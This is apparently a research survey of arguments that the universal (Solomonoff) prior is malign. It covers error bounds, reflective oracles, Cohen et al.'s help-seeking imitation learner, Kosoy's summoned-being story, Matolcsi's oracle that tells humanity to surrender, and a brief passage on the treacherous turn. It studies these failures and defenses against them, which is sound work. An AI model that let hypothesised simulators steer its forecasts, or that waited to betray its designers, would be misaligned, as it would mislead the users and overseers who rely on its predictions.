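*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why ordinary universal predictors cannot do what the simulators would need. Such a predictor mixes all the hypotheses in a class, but its forecasts are harder to compute than anything in that class. Giving every program an ordinary oracle, whose answers are fixed, does not help, because the new mixture is too hard to compute even with that oracle.

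With a reflective oracle, the class of hypotheses in the mixture includes the mixture itself and every hypothesis that a program can compute from the mixture's forecasts. The predictor can therefore give weight to a world whose inhabitants look up its forecast before they decide what to do. According to nostalgebraist's argument, people in a computable world lack this access.

Kusum uses this property to study data that depend on the forecasts. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, and an adversary who knows the forecasts chooses the odd bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the original universal prior can fail to learn this rule, though a rescaled version learns it. Kusum proves that the probability that the reflective predictor assigns to the correct even bit approaches 1. The proof assumes that the rule holds forever and concerns long-run accuracy, so it does not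 determine how much weight the predictor gives to simulators.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that must predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent can reliably learn the truth only if its hypotheses include the world it lives in, along with itself and any similar agents in that world. The ordinary universal prior does not meet this requirement, because an agent that uses it is not computable enough to appear in any of the prior's hypotheses.

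Reflective oracles solve the problem, but Meulemans and colleagues point out a drawback. When a program runs forever without printing its next bit, the oracle may assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, so part of the forecast can come from programs that predicted nothing. They design an oracle that leaves these programs out. It answers questions about a single predictor, a mixture of all programs that can consult the oracle a limited number of times for each bit they print. The definition is circular, and their main result here is a proof that an oracle satisfying it exists.

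Their design requires every agent to use the same prior. Christiano's simulators save bits by looking for users whose universal machine makes the simulators' world simple, and this model cannot represent that choice. Reflective oracles do allow agents with different priors. The limit on questions also prevents agents from planning over an infinite future, though they can plan a chosen number of steps ahead.

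These constructions show that a predictor and the agents who reason about it can coexist without contradiction. But the constructions use programs that consult an uncomputable oracle, so the resulting priors differ from the universal prior. nostalgebraist had already made this point about any attempt to give simulators direct access to the prior. Kusum notes that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's behavior but cannot determine how close they are. Simulators in a computable world could make such guesses, but they would have to choose their message without knowing whether the guesses were accurate enough.

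## What the error bounds rule out and what they allow

When the data come from a computable source, a theorem bounds the universal prior's total error over all time. This bound includes any errors that simulators cause, so even simulators who understood their user perfectly could not mislead that user without limit. How much this protects the user depends on how much harm errors within the bound can do.

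### The loss bound

The mixture ξ is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. If μ is the true hypothesis, with weight 2^(−K(μ)), then

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), for every string x.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance and derives the error bounds from it. The simplest one uses logarithmic loss. If the forecast gave probability p to the bit that then arrived, the loss is log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the losses add up to log₂(1/ξ(x)). Dominance then gives

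total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the true hypothesis + K(μ).

If the true hypothesis μ predicts every bit with certainty, its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most K(μ) bits in total, however long the data run. If K(μ) is 500, the mixture can assign the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 500 times.

Solomonoff's version of the bound also covers sources that involve chance. As Rathmanner and Hutter state it, the expected squared differences between the prior's probability for the next bit and the true probability add up over all time to less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, provided the data come from a computable source. For a 500-bit source the sum is below about 347, leaving the constant aside, so the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 10 percentage points is below 34,700. Hutter proved in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*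 that if the prior is used to name the next bit instead of giving a probability, the number of errors is finite whenever it would be finite for someone who knew the true probabilities.

### One switch

Suppose the plain hypothesis is true and takes 500 bits to specify, while a malign simulation hypothesis takes 480 bits, including those that specify when the switch happens. The odds favor the malign hypothesis by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until the switch, so data from before it doesn't change these odds.

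At the switch, the malign hypothesis predicts a 0, but a 1 arrives. The forecast had given the 1 a probability of about one in a million, so the user loses 20 bits. This rules out the malign hypothesis, and the plain one determines the forecasts from then on.

Such surprises can't go on indefinitely. When the plain hypothesis predicts a bit correctly, its share of the weight is divided by the probability that the forecast gave to that bit. A 20-bit surprise therefore multiplies the share by about a million. The share starts at 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and cannot exceed 1, so at most 25 surprises of this size can occur. Even two would require something like a 460-bit malign hypothesis that switches first and a 480-bit one that switches later.

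The loss still to come is at most log₂(1/s), where s is the plain hypothesis's current share. In the two-hypothesis example, s is about 2⁻²⁰ before the switch, so the bound allows only one more such surprise. But users cannot calculate this bound, because they don't know which hypothesis is the plain one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that no algorithm can find the best bound of this kind, since description length is uncomputable.

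One surprise may be enough to harm the user if it affects a decision that nobody can reverse. The bound's limit of 24 more surprises does not help in that case.

A sharper bound takes account of what the user has already seen. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows why one might want it, using a sequence that repeats a single picture of about six million random bits. The total bound allows millions of errors, although any reasonable predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. In Hutter's version, the expected error after n observations x is at most

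(K(μ | x) + K(n)) · ln 2, plus a constant.

A forecast's error here ranges from 0, when the forecast matches the true probabilities, to 2, when it is certain and wrong. The bound could rule out even one certain and wrong forecast only if the sum in the brackets were below 3 bits, and K(n) alone is larger than that for almost every n.

### What a date costs

A program that follows the apparent laws up to step n and then departs from them has to specify n, which takes K(n) bits. After n ones in a row, the prior's probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the prior gives a 0 more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because the rounder number has a shorter description. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, and mentions the software failures that people expected on January 1, 2000. He adds that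 someone unsure of the exact number of past observations would average over n, which smooths out the peaks. Averaging would do less to lower the probability of a departure if the simulators wait for a type of event, since "the first time anyone asks for the design of a weapon" can be a short description whatever the step number.

Easily described dates, like Wyeth's pivotal moments, become rarer as time passes. Suppose that 15 of the malign hypothesis's 480 bits specify the date, leaving 465 for the rest of the program. A version that switches at another date outweighs the 500-bit plain hypothesis only if that date can be described in fewer than 35 bits. Fewer than 2³⁵ dates, or about 34 billion, have descriptions that short. A camera that records a million bits per second produces about 3 × 10¹³ bits in a year, and each bit is a possible date for the switch. Fewer than one in 900 of the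 first year's dates could therefore have a short enough description, and fewer than one in 900,000 over a thousand years.

The probability of a wrong prediction nevertheless falls extremely slowly. The numbers 1/n² have a finite sum, so they can be turned into a code that describes n in about log₂(n²) bits plus a constant. The shortest description of n is no longer than that, so 2^(−K(n)) never falls below some fixed fraction of 1/n². The same argument works for any computable list of positive numbers with a finite sum. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) concludes that the probability of a wrong prediction falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum, and that predictions are occasionally poor at times that have simple descriptions.

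No program can calculate, for each k, a date after which every switch takes more than k bits to describe. If one could, then for large k the program and the number k would together describe that date in fewer than k bits.

Hutter also proves an upper bound, which he calls weak. Up to a constant factor, the probability of a wrong prediction at step n is at most 2^(2L − K(n)), where L is the length of the shortest program for the data and K(n) is the number of bits needed to describe n. With L = 500, the bound excludes nothing until a date takes more than 1,000 bits to describe, which requires a number with roughly 300 digits.

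Simulators also cannot use the same weight at two dates. Suppose they hold a million times the plain hypothesis's weight and divide it equally among 1,000 dates. At the first date only a thousandth of them switch, so the forecast gives the false bit a probability of 0.1 percent. That probability reaches about 10 percent only at the tenth date from the end and about 50 percent at the second to last. Over all 1,000 dates the user loses about 20 bits, half of them at the last date. Simulators who care mainly about one decision would therefore do better to all switch at the same date.

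These limits support Wyeth's argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that an undisturbed user should eventually stop expecting an intervention. Wyeth adds in the comments that the user starts to learn as soon as the simulation hypothesis predicts something different, for instance when a promised reward does not arrive. Threats may stay credible longer, because a user who always obeys never finds out whether the simulators would carry them out.

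### Whether a rare error fits under the bound

Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about the computable imitation of the prior that limits the length and running time of programs. The commenter defending it argued that it behaves sanely, because its total expected loss exceeds that of any predictor within the limits by at most that predictor's description length.

A critic answered that this bound concerns a sum over all predictions, whereas a program with goals of its own needs only one false prediction at the right time. Such a program could predict well for any length of time and stay far below the bound. It could also make false predictions about the results of actions the user is unlikely to take, and the user would rarely discover these errors. The critic offered about $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could exclude such programs. The reply only restated that the bound covers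 the total expected error.

The worked example supports the critic. Over a trillion predictions, one 20-bit surprise adds 2 × 10⁻¹¹ bits to the average loss, so even an excellent average gives almost no information about how accurate the most important forecast is.

The critic also objected that simulating our universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so a limit on running time would usually exclude it and remove the plain hypothesis from the comparison. A search through the remaining programs might instead find a compact learning program, which could have goals. The defender replied that most of science also relies on approximations that take little computation, and that the shortest way to write a program is almost never a general learner that runs it. The critic said that describing even a moderately complex world can take more bits than describing many kinds of learner. Neither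 gave lengths for such programs.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same problem for trained systems, using Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for a system that behaves well until it benefits from betraying its designers. It describes this as an error that the system can make where it does the most damage. One proposed defense is to repeatedly stage a fake end of training, so that a system waiting for its release would reveal itself during a rehearsal. *Embedded Agency* predicts that this kind of learning will converge poorly.

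### Worlds that respond to the forecast

A reviewer of Xu's essay thought the error bounds made the whole argument suspicious. With enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Simulators in such a world cannot keep misleading anyone, because every false prediction reduces their weight. The reviewer concluded that the problem must disappear if the user feeds in enough data before asking for any forecast, but conceded that nobody can calculate how much is enough.

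In the worked example, if a user feeds in only data from before the switch, the odds stay at a million to one no matter how much data there is. "Enough" data therefore has to include the occasions on which the simulators would act.

The reviewer also pointed out that the guarantee assumes a computable source, so it fails in any world that reacts to the predictor's uncomputable forecasts. Someone might always make the opposite of the forecast happen, or a forecast might fulfill itself, as when a prediction that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* had already noted a similar failure for two interacting AIXI agents, which both use the universal prior.

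The reviewer inferred from this that the prior is malign only in certain environments, and expected the problem to go away once researchers had a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

A commenter doubted this, since simulators could wait for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. The commenter agreed that a malign prior would not matter much if users learned the right answer after every important decision and had time to recover from their mistakes. The reviewer replied that feedback matters mainly as information. If users can tell which answer is right in every class of problem that simulators can recognize, they can put examples of each class into the training data. The commenter answered that users must also find those problems in advance, and that learning the right answer after a catastrophic mistake is too late.

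### A predictor that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that gets the answer before it acts. It imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, and can hand any decision back to that person. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions and a prior over them, which may favor short programs. It updates their weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it does the following:

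1. It ranks the hypotheses by their current weight.
2. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. It picks an action with these probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

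Suppose the learner keeps two hypotheses. One gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The learner goes left with probability 0.2, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.7. If both hypotheses gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

In the example of the switch, the plain hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight. If α is one in ten million, the learner keeps it. At the switch, the malign and plain hypotheses assign probability 1 to different actions, so every action gets probability zero from at least one of them, and the learner is sure to ask. The demonstrator's choice then eliminates the malign hypothesis, so the 20-bit surprise leads to one question. If α is one in a hundred thousand, the learner drops the plain hypothesis and does what the simulators want.

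Let w be the prior weight of the hypothesis that correctly describes the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner keeps this hypothesis at every step with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. With α a thousandth of w, that is 99.9 percent. They also bound how often it asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

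Because this sum is finite, the probability of asking shrinks toward zero, although the learner may never stop asking altogether.

As long as the learner keeps the true hypothesis, it is never more likely than the demonstrator to pick a given action by itself. If the times it asks are also counted, the probability of any action at a single step is at most twice the demonstrator's. These differences can accumulate over a long run. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event remains unlikely under the learner if it would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, their formula puts the probability of a disaster below 1 percent only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it was below about one in 10^(1,600,000).

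The environment may respond to the learner's actions in any way and never has to restart, so the guarantee covers some cases where the reviewer's argument fails. But the proofs require that the list of hypotheses contain an exact description of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. The result about unlikely events also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator react to who chose an action. The designer has to set α below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general method for doing this.

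One experiment tested the learner on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. It used about half a million hypotheses and set α to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked about 487 times per run on average, or for roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests, and no client left. The hypotheses differed in how often the agent would choose each feature of a restaurant, not in what it would do on rare occasions, so ordinary requests soon distinguished them.

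The guarantee becomes very weak when the true hypothesis is long. If w is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and α is a thousandth of that, the bound on the sum of θ³ exceeds 10⁶¹², which would allow the learner to query the demonstrator at every step for longer than any world is likely to last. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator make all the choices at first, so that the data raise the weight of the true hypothesis before the learner takes over. They warn that this helps little if most hypotheses behave almost alike during that period. In their extreme case, each hypothesis differs from the true one at a single step, and no two differ from it at the same step, so the data eliminate them one at a time. Malign hypotheses that differ only in when they switch form such a set.

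## Whether a high weight on simulators is an error or a sound inference

Suppose Christiano's argument succeeds and simulators hold most of the universal prior's weight at some important decision. If the prior is a good guide to what to believe, someone using it is probably in a simulation and should act accordingly, so the simulators have not tricked them. If the user should not believe they are in a simulation, the prior contains a mistake that its critics should be able to identify.

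Wyeth long used this dilemma to dismiss the argument. He explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that he considered the universal prior a correct way of forming beliefs. If the prior gave a high probability to interference by simulators, then everyone had reason to expect interference, and this was "not really an attack at all."

One reader of Xu's essay saw some influence from other worlds as a benefit. Leaves, legs and bilateral symmetry probably evolve in many worlds, so a prior that gives weight to worlds with life would help a program compress photographs of plants and animals. The reader also thought that anyone who wants the right values could learn something from what agents in many worlds value. Someone replied that this second benefit is real if there are moral facts to discover. But both benefits come from what agents and living things are generally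 like. Simulators who make a switch choose a bit for its effect on the user, and that bit doesn't help the user predict or compress anything.

### The summoned being

Xu's essay treats the universal prior as a strange and somewhat distorted model of reasoning. Vanessa Kosoy disagreed in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, arguing that the same thing would happen to any sufficiently powerful Cartesian inductor. Such a predictor's hypotheses describe its input stream and do not treat the predictor as a physical part of the world. Each hypothesis therefore needs a bridge rule, which connects its description of the world to the inputs. For a program that computes a world, the bridge rule consists of the pointer and the instructions for turning what it points to into bits.

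Kosoy illustrates the problem with a story. A highly intelligent being wakes up without memories in a chalk circle. Seven wizards explain that they have summoned it to repair a weakness in the fabric of their world. Their spell has made it want to help whoever summoned it and look for theories that explain its own observations. It soon works out the world's laws, which are simple. But the laws don't explain why it sees the world from the position of the summoned being rather than that of a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea.

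The being then develops "metacosmology", the study of which simple worlds produce intelligent life and what their civilizations do. It concludes that many civilizations would want to simulate exactly its point of view. They would store the simulation in the simplest part of their world they could control, so that the being would conclude it was being simulated. It decides that these simulators are its true summoners and prepares to serve them. In an alternative ending, it only expects them to make its world depart from the apparent laws.

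The simulation hypothesis gets its whole advantage over the plain hypothesis from a shorter bridge rule. It does not explain the laws of the wizards' world any better. According to Kosoy's review, the result requires a preference for simple explanations, Cartesian hypotheses, and enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology. Any powerful agent needs the preference for simplicity, and it would be dangerous to rely on the agent being too weak to work out metacosmology. The remaining option is to drop the Cartesian hypotheses, and Kosoy has proposed a theory of prediction that does without bridge rules.

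The being only estimates what civilizations in general would do and never runs the simulators' world, so the story doesn't require anyone to compute the universal prior. A commenter thought that a predictor whose hypotheses contain agents much smarter than itself must be using its resources badly, since it could have used them to be that smart. Kosoy answered that reasoning about such agents takes far less computation than running them. The commenter agreed that this was better but still found it wasteful to learn about the world by reasoning about other agents who reason about the world.

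### Whether the evidence depends on who is looking

Another commenter thought that no person would reason as the being does, because people respond much more strongly to what is in front of them than to abstract hypotheticals. The commenter said that no metacosmological argument would persuade them to stab a relative. Kosoy replied that people already do alarming things to those they love when convinced it will help, such as letting a surgeon cut them open. The commenter could not imagine being more than 95 percent confident in any such argument, because they would still doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about at all.

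Kosoy attributed this doubt to nobody knowing metacosmology yet. Suppose metacosmology explained the precise values of some physical constants as the ones simulators like to simulate, and no other theory explained them. Kosoy thinks it would then be entirely rational to reason about the world by reasoning about simulators.

The constants would be evidence for everybody, since the wizards and the milkmaid could measure them too, but only the summoned being has the evidence of being the one summoned. Kosoy used this difference to answer a further challenge from the commenter, who asked whether Kosoy would come to believe the simulators' story after enough study of metacosmology. The commenter argued that if so, Kosoy should be on the simulators' side, and if not, an equally good reasoner would not believe the story either. Kosoy replied that the conclusion depends on the point of view. The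 milkmaid has less reason to accept it, because few simulators would bother to target a milkmaid, and any who did would probably not be the ones who target the summoned being.

Two excellent reasoners who talk to each other and agree about the laws of their world could therefore make different forecasts of the same event, which suggests a fault in the method. A defender of the prior could answer that the two reasoners have different evidence, because each is certain only of its own experiences and may doubt that the other exists.

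Kosoy also considered whether a Cartesian inductor could correct itself. One of its hypotheses might be an agent that studies the world without giving any viewpoint a special role. Kosoy suggested that people may do physics this way, which may explain why science took so long to begin and why people resisted the idea that the Earth is not at the center of the universe. But such an agent would have its own aim, something like making itself as probable as possible. The inductor's hypotheses might then include two kinds of untrustworthy agent instead of one.

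### A prior that ignores the predictor

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, the theory of idealized agents. He mostly credits Sam Eisenstat, though Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant also took part. He was persuaded by the fact that the universal prior gives no extra weight to hypotheses in which a computer or an agent does the predicting, whereas people take it for granted that anyone who makes predictions about our world is part of it.

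This omission accounts for part of the anthropic update, which is the number of bits that simulators save by copying only important users of the prior. Someone who assumed from the start that the stream reaches a predictor would not favor a hypothesis for implying it. On this account, the universal prior makes an ordinary mistake because it counts something the user already knows as new evidence.

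Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for intelligent design, addressed to someone who believes that mind and matter are separate. The design argument is that it is surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you, in which case you should find out what it wants and do it. Wyeth used to assume that such reasoning would fail under the universal prior because a creator adds complexity. He now believes that the prior gives it more weight than people should.

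He still has many reservations, because the argument demands a lot of the simulators' world:

- Its laws must be computationally simple.
- It must evolve intelligent life, without a built-in specification of intelligence.
- Life must evolve fairly early.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing worlds with which they have no causal contact. Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake.
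- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with rival simulators, which is difficult without access to the exact prior.

The user's world must be computable and preferably simple. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about the simulators, although they cannot calculate the prior either.

A long list of conditions does not refute the argument by itself. If each of the six conditions on the simulators' world held in one in a thousand of the worlds that met the previous conditions, together they would reduce the simulators' lead by about 60 bits. But if no sensible civilization cares about worlds beyond its causal reach, the reduction is unlimited. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice", and he is unsure whether the question has any practical relevance. Any robot that people could build would use an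 approximation of the prior, and the argument may or may not apply to that approximation.

One commenter objected that a user can't learn what simulators want just from being in a simulation, because civilizations with almost any values might run one. Wyeth replied that if only one world of this kind existed, the prior would predict its inhabitants' values, though the prediction might be hard to work out. Wyeth added that if there were many such worlds, their inhabitants' values might still have enough in common to shift forecasts in the same direction.

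Another commenter said the mistake was in the weights themselves. Suppose a user's prior gives some outer world 1,000 times the weight of the user's own. An offer of 1 percent of that world then seems worth ten times everything in the user's world. If the two worlds deserve equal weight, a user who accepts gives up everything for a hundredth of its value. The commenter argued that any fixed prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude leaves its user open to such offers, whether or not it favors short programs. Wyeth answered that his list of obstacles would protect many other priors too. The commenter eventually agreed that the problem was unlikely to arise in practice, but for a different reason. The commenter thought the first very capable AI systems would probably rely on rough common sense, as people do, and adopt a formal prior only after considering problems like this one.

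### An argument that does not need programs

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting simulations. He imagines an oracle, here an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity has to decide whether to fight a neighboring alien civilization or accept its unjust demands. It asks the oracle which choice its president would approve of ten years later. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the president would be pleased. But the oracle reasons as follows:

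1. Decisions this important are rare in unsimulated worlds, and simulating one is cheap if the simulators compute only the oracle and its inputs. There could be millions of simulated cases for each real one.
2. The oracle is therefore probably in a simulation.
3. A natural reason to run such simulations is to influence oracles in unsimulated worlds that reason in this way.
4. Across all civilizations, the aliens' values are more common than human values, so the simulators probably favor the aliens.
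5. If the oracle recommends war, the simulators will probably show it a disapproving president. If it recommends giving in, they will show it an approving one.

The oracle predicts that the president will approve of giving in, and the humans, who are not in a simulation, surrender.

According to Matolcsi, this makes several disputed questions irrelevant, including whether life can arise in very short programs, whether its inhabitants can control simple parts of their world, and how anyone could use an uncomputable prior. The simulators could live in a universe like ours and simply run more simulations. He uses the universal prior only because oracles can't be counted in an infinite universe and must be weighted instead, as in UDASSA. A single simulation in a place with a very short description can then have as much weight as many others.

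The questions that Matolcsi sets aside matter again when observers are weighted instead of counted. Under the universal prior, a million extra copies may add almost nothing if the shortest way to specify one is to give its position in a numbered list. His argument shows that a predictor that counts observers equally can end up in the oracle's position, but it does not show that the universal prior gives most of its weight to simulators. That still depends on how simply a program can specify them and their output.

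Wyeth commented on this essay before changing his mind. He called the argument a correct generalization and liked that it showed how little the original argument relied on reliable calculations. He did not believe either version applied to people, oracles or Solomonoff induction, because it is very easy to misjudge description lengths by intuition.

### Where the oracle went wrong

Matolcsi thinks the oracle's probabilities may be right for the oracle and wrong for the humans. In the story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it heard him speak. Their disagreement resembles the one between the summoned being and the milkmaid, and neither side can use its own experience to convince the other.

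Matolcsi, however, thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for a probability. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, and a good result is worth 1 in each simulation and a billion in the real world. Giving in then gains a total of a million across the simulations, while going to war gains a billion in the real world. War therefore gains 1,000 times as much, even though the oracle has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being in the real world.

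Matolcsi applies this to himself and thinks he is probably in a small simulation whenever he writes about simulations, since simulators might be especially interested in such moments. He therefore thinks there is a decent chance that he will see a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes, just before the simulators shut him down. Yet he would not bet $100 on seeing it, because he could do nothing with the money if he won. He makes most decisions as if he lived in an unsimulated world.

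This remedy allows simulators to offer large rewards. If they promised the user something valuable in their own world, the promise would count in the sum, and Matolcsi considers that a fair deal. He objects only to humanity giving up nearly everything for one pleasing observation.

One commenter objected that the oracle in the story was defective, since it worked well in simulated worlds and terribly in the real one, and denied that the universal prior rewards this kind of accuracy. Another proposed giving the oracle the goal of accurately answering its makers in the unsimulated world, so that it would not care how it performed in simulations. A third thought the oracle had made an elementary error in concluding that it was simulated. Matolcsi replied that this was not an error, because most beings like the oracle are in simulations.

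Other objections concerned what the simulators want. If every aim is as likely as its opposite, the oracle has no reason to favor one answer. Matolcsi answered that all possible simulators share at least one interest, which is for humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and then serves the whole range of their values. A critic still doubted that any amount of computing could reveal that range, because gaining influence is useful for almost any aim and so is weak evidence of which aim a simulator has.

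One commenter compared the oracle's reasoning to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens an enormous harm that the victim can't rule out. An agent that gave in to such threats would soon lose everything, so the commenter expected developers to train this tendency out of AI systems long before they became superhuman. Matolcsi agreed that ordinary training would not produce his oracle and described the story as mostly a thought experiment. The comparison is imperfect because Pascal's mugger relies on a tiny probability of a huge loss, whereas the oracle considers the simulators' interference probable.

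A more radical criticism was that there is no fact about which of its many copies an agent is. On this view, an agent with copies in many worlds can only decide how much to care about the effects in each, so choosing a prior over worlds is partly like choosing values. Matolcsi, however, found it plausible that the right weights are an objective fact that people could discover. If the criticism is right, there are no true weights, but the prior could still be mistaken in the sense that users who considered the consequences would reject its weights.

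### How many people consult the prior

In 2022 Charlie Steiner checked his intuition that the universal prior was not particularly malign. He had thought that there were too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating. His rough estimates convinced him, at about 85 percent confidence, that the prior is malign, but also that this hardly matters.

Steiner starts with a person who receives 10⁷ bits per second for 80 years, or about 10¹⁶ bits in total. A plain program for these bits could not list the state of the Earth, which has about 10⁵¹ electrons. It would instead compute the whole universe, which is more regular and might take only a few hundred bits. The program must then describe the kind of system the observer is. Steiner estimates a few thousand bits for a simple computer and about 10⁸ for a human, based on functional DNA. The program must also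 single out one observer from all those of the same kind with different memories, across every branch of the quantum multiverse. He expects this last part to be large compared with the rest.

The simulators' program must specify their universe, a conspicuous place in it where they write their message, and a code that identifies the user of the prior whose data they copy. Steiner guesses that the first two parts take about as many bits as the corresponding parts of the plain program. If so, which program is shorter depends mainly on whether it takes fewer bits to single out that user from similar observers in our universe or from everyone in any universe who uses the prior.

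If only one person in our universe ever consults the prior, the simulators need to specify little more than our universe, so Steiner expects them to control the forecast. If every similar observer consults it, both programs have to pick out one observer from the same group, but the simulators must also specify our universe, so their program gets less weight. Steiner makes an exception for someone who stands out, such as the first person to use the prior for a crucial decision.

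Suppose that singling out one observer from all similar ones takes 10,000 bits, and that specifying our universe takes 300. The simulators lead by 9,700 bits if there is a single user and trail by 300 if every similar observer is a user. They lead only if fewer than one similar observer in 2³⁰⁰ uses the prior. This casts doubt on Steiner's exception, because the multiverse could have a first user in each of many branches. Even if only one similar observer in a trillion were a first user, the simulators would save just 40 bits by choosing from that group, less than the 300 they need.

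Steiner also offers a partial answer to the problem that simulators in a computable world cannot simulate someone with access to the exact prior. He supposes that the user's world is computable except for a device that gives the prior's forecasts. The simulators can run this world until someone first uses the device. If they control its answer, they can predict what happens next. Otherwise they can run the world once for every possible answer, and their program needs one extra bit for each bit of the answer. Programs without simulators generally need the same extra bits, because they cannot calculate the device's answers either.

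Steiner calls the problem a curiosity because nobody has such a device. Without one, the simulators have no reason to care about us, and the approximations people use leave out worlds they can't run. A commenter suggested that an AI could still guess what the most likely simulators would want. The reply was that inhabitants of a simple universe don't necessarily have simple desires, as humans show, and that the effect of their desires on a string of bits is even harder to predict. Exceptions might exist, such as a bomb that would destroy the universe if the next bit were a 1. Simulators would probably avoid sending a 1, unless they were competing with that universe or found its destruction funny.

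### Whether manipulators would hold back

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a case where every civilization distrusts the prior, so nobody gains by manipulating it. This case assumes that how humans reason is evidence of how civilizations elsewhere reason. The same assumption could give a civilization a reason not to manipulate anyone, even if others still use the prior. If it decides to corrupt other reasoners' forecasts, it should expect similar civilizations to do the same, and some of them might target it. All of them would be better off with reliable forecasts. But this can deter only civilizations that rely on such a prior themselves, because the others' forecasts can't be corrupted this way. Successful simulators are also most likely to live in the simplest worlds, where they have little to fear from civilizations in more complicated worlds, whose programs have much less weight.

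One of Matolcsi's commenters expected restraint for a different reason. The commenter argued that civilizations that value what happens across all worlds, in proportion to each world's weight, would use more resources on manipulation than they gained from taking over a world, and would do better to trade with its inhabitants. Like Christiano's reply about competition, this argument depends on how many resources an attempt requires and how much control is worth, and the commenter gave no figures for either.

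Xu notes that simulators who took over another world could use it to influence more users of the prior. He adds that extra worlds might not increase their influence much, because the prior penalizes complexity exponentially. He concludes that the effect could be very strong or nonexistent.

Some simulators might not want to deceive anyone. Xu suggests that unimportant decisions could attract agents who enjoy predicting well and who concentrate on users whose prior favors them. These agents might outperform other programs in the long run. They could still be dangerous, because they might try to make the user's world more predictable. Xu is not confident about any of these motives and warns that speculation about simulated agents' preferences is likely to go wrong.

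### Refusing to reward simulators

Users might be able to remove simulators' incentive. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that simulators would try to influence a prior only if its user would do what they wanted. A user who reliably refused would then have no simulators to worry about. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, writes that anyone who studies metacosmology would need to commit in advance to rejecting blackmail from potential simulators. A commenter on Steiner's essay proposed never checking whether one is in a simulation. Simulators who foresaw this would not bother to run many copies, so assuming that one isn't simulated would make it more likely to be true.

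Another commenter objected that a rule for choosing actions needs a model of the situation, and that the model comes from the prior. If the prior is malign, the user applies the rule to a malign model. To the user, the influence of simulators in the prior looks like ordinary beliefs about what will happen, such as a sudden expectation that most of the available actions will end in disaster. Even a decision to distrust one's beliefs would rest on a belief that something had corrupted them.

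The first commenter tried to make the idea precise. Call the simulators malign toward a user if, given the user's observations O,

P(real world | O) < P(simulated by them in order to influence the user | O).

The probability on the right depends on whether simulators expect to gain influence. If the user's way of deciding ignores their simulations, the simulators gain nothing and run none, so that probability falls to zero. The critic did not see what ignoring a simulation could mean for an agent that has to trust its own model of the world. The first commenter admitted that nobody has yet formalized the type of decision theory this reply requires.

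The two commenters had different kinds of influence in mind. Refusal works best against threats and promises, because the user knows what the simulators want and can decline to do it. If the simulators alter one of the prior's forecasts, the user may see only a number, such as a 90 percent probability that a bridge will collapse. To refuse their influence, the user would have to know what the number would be without it.

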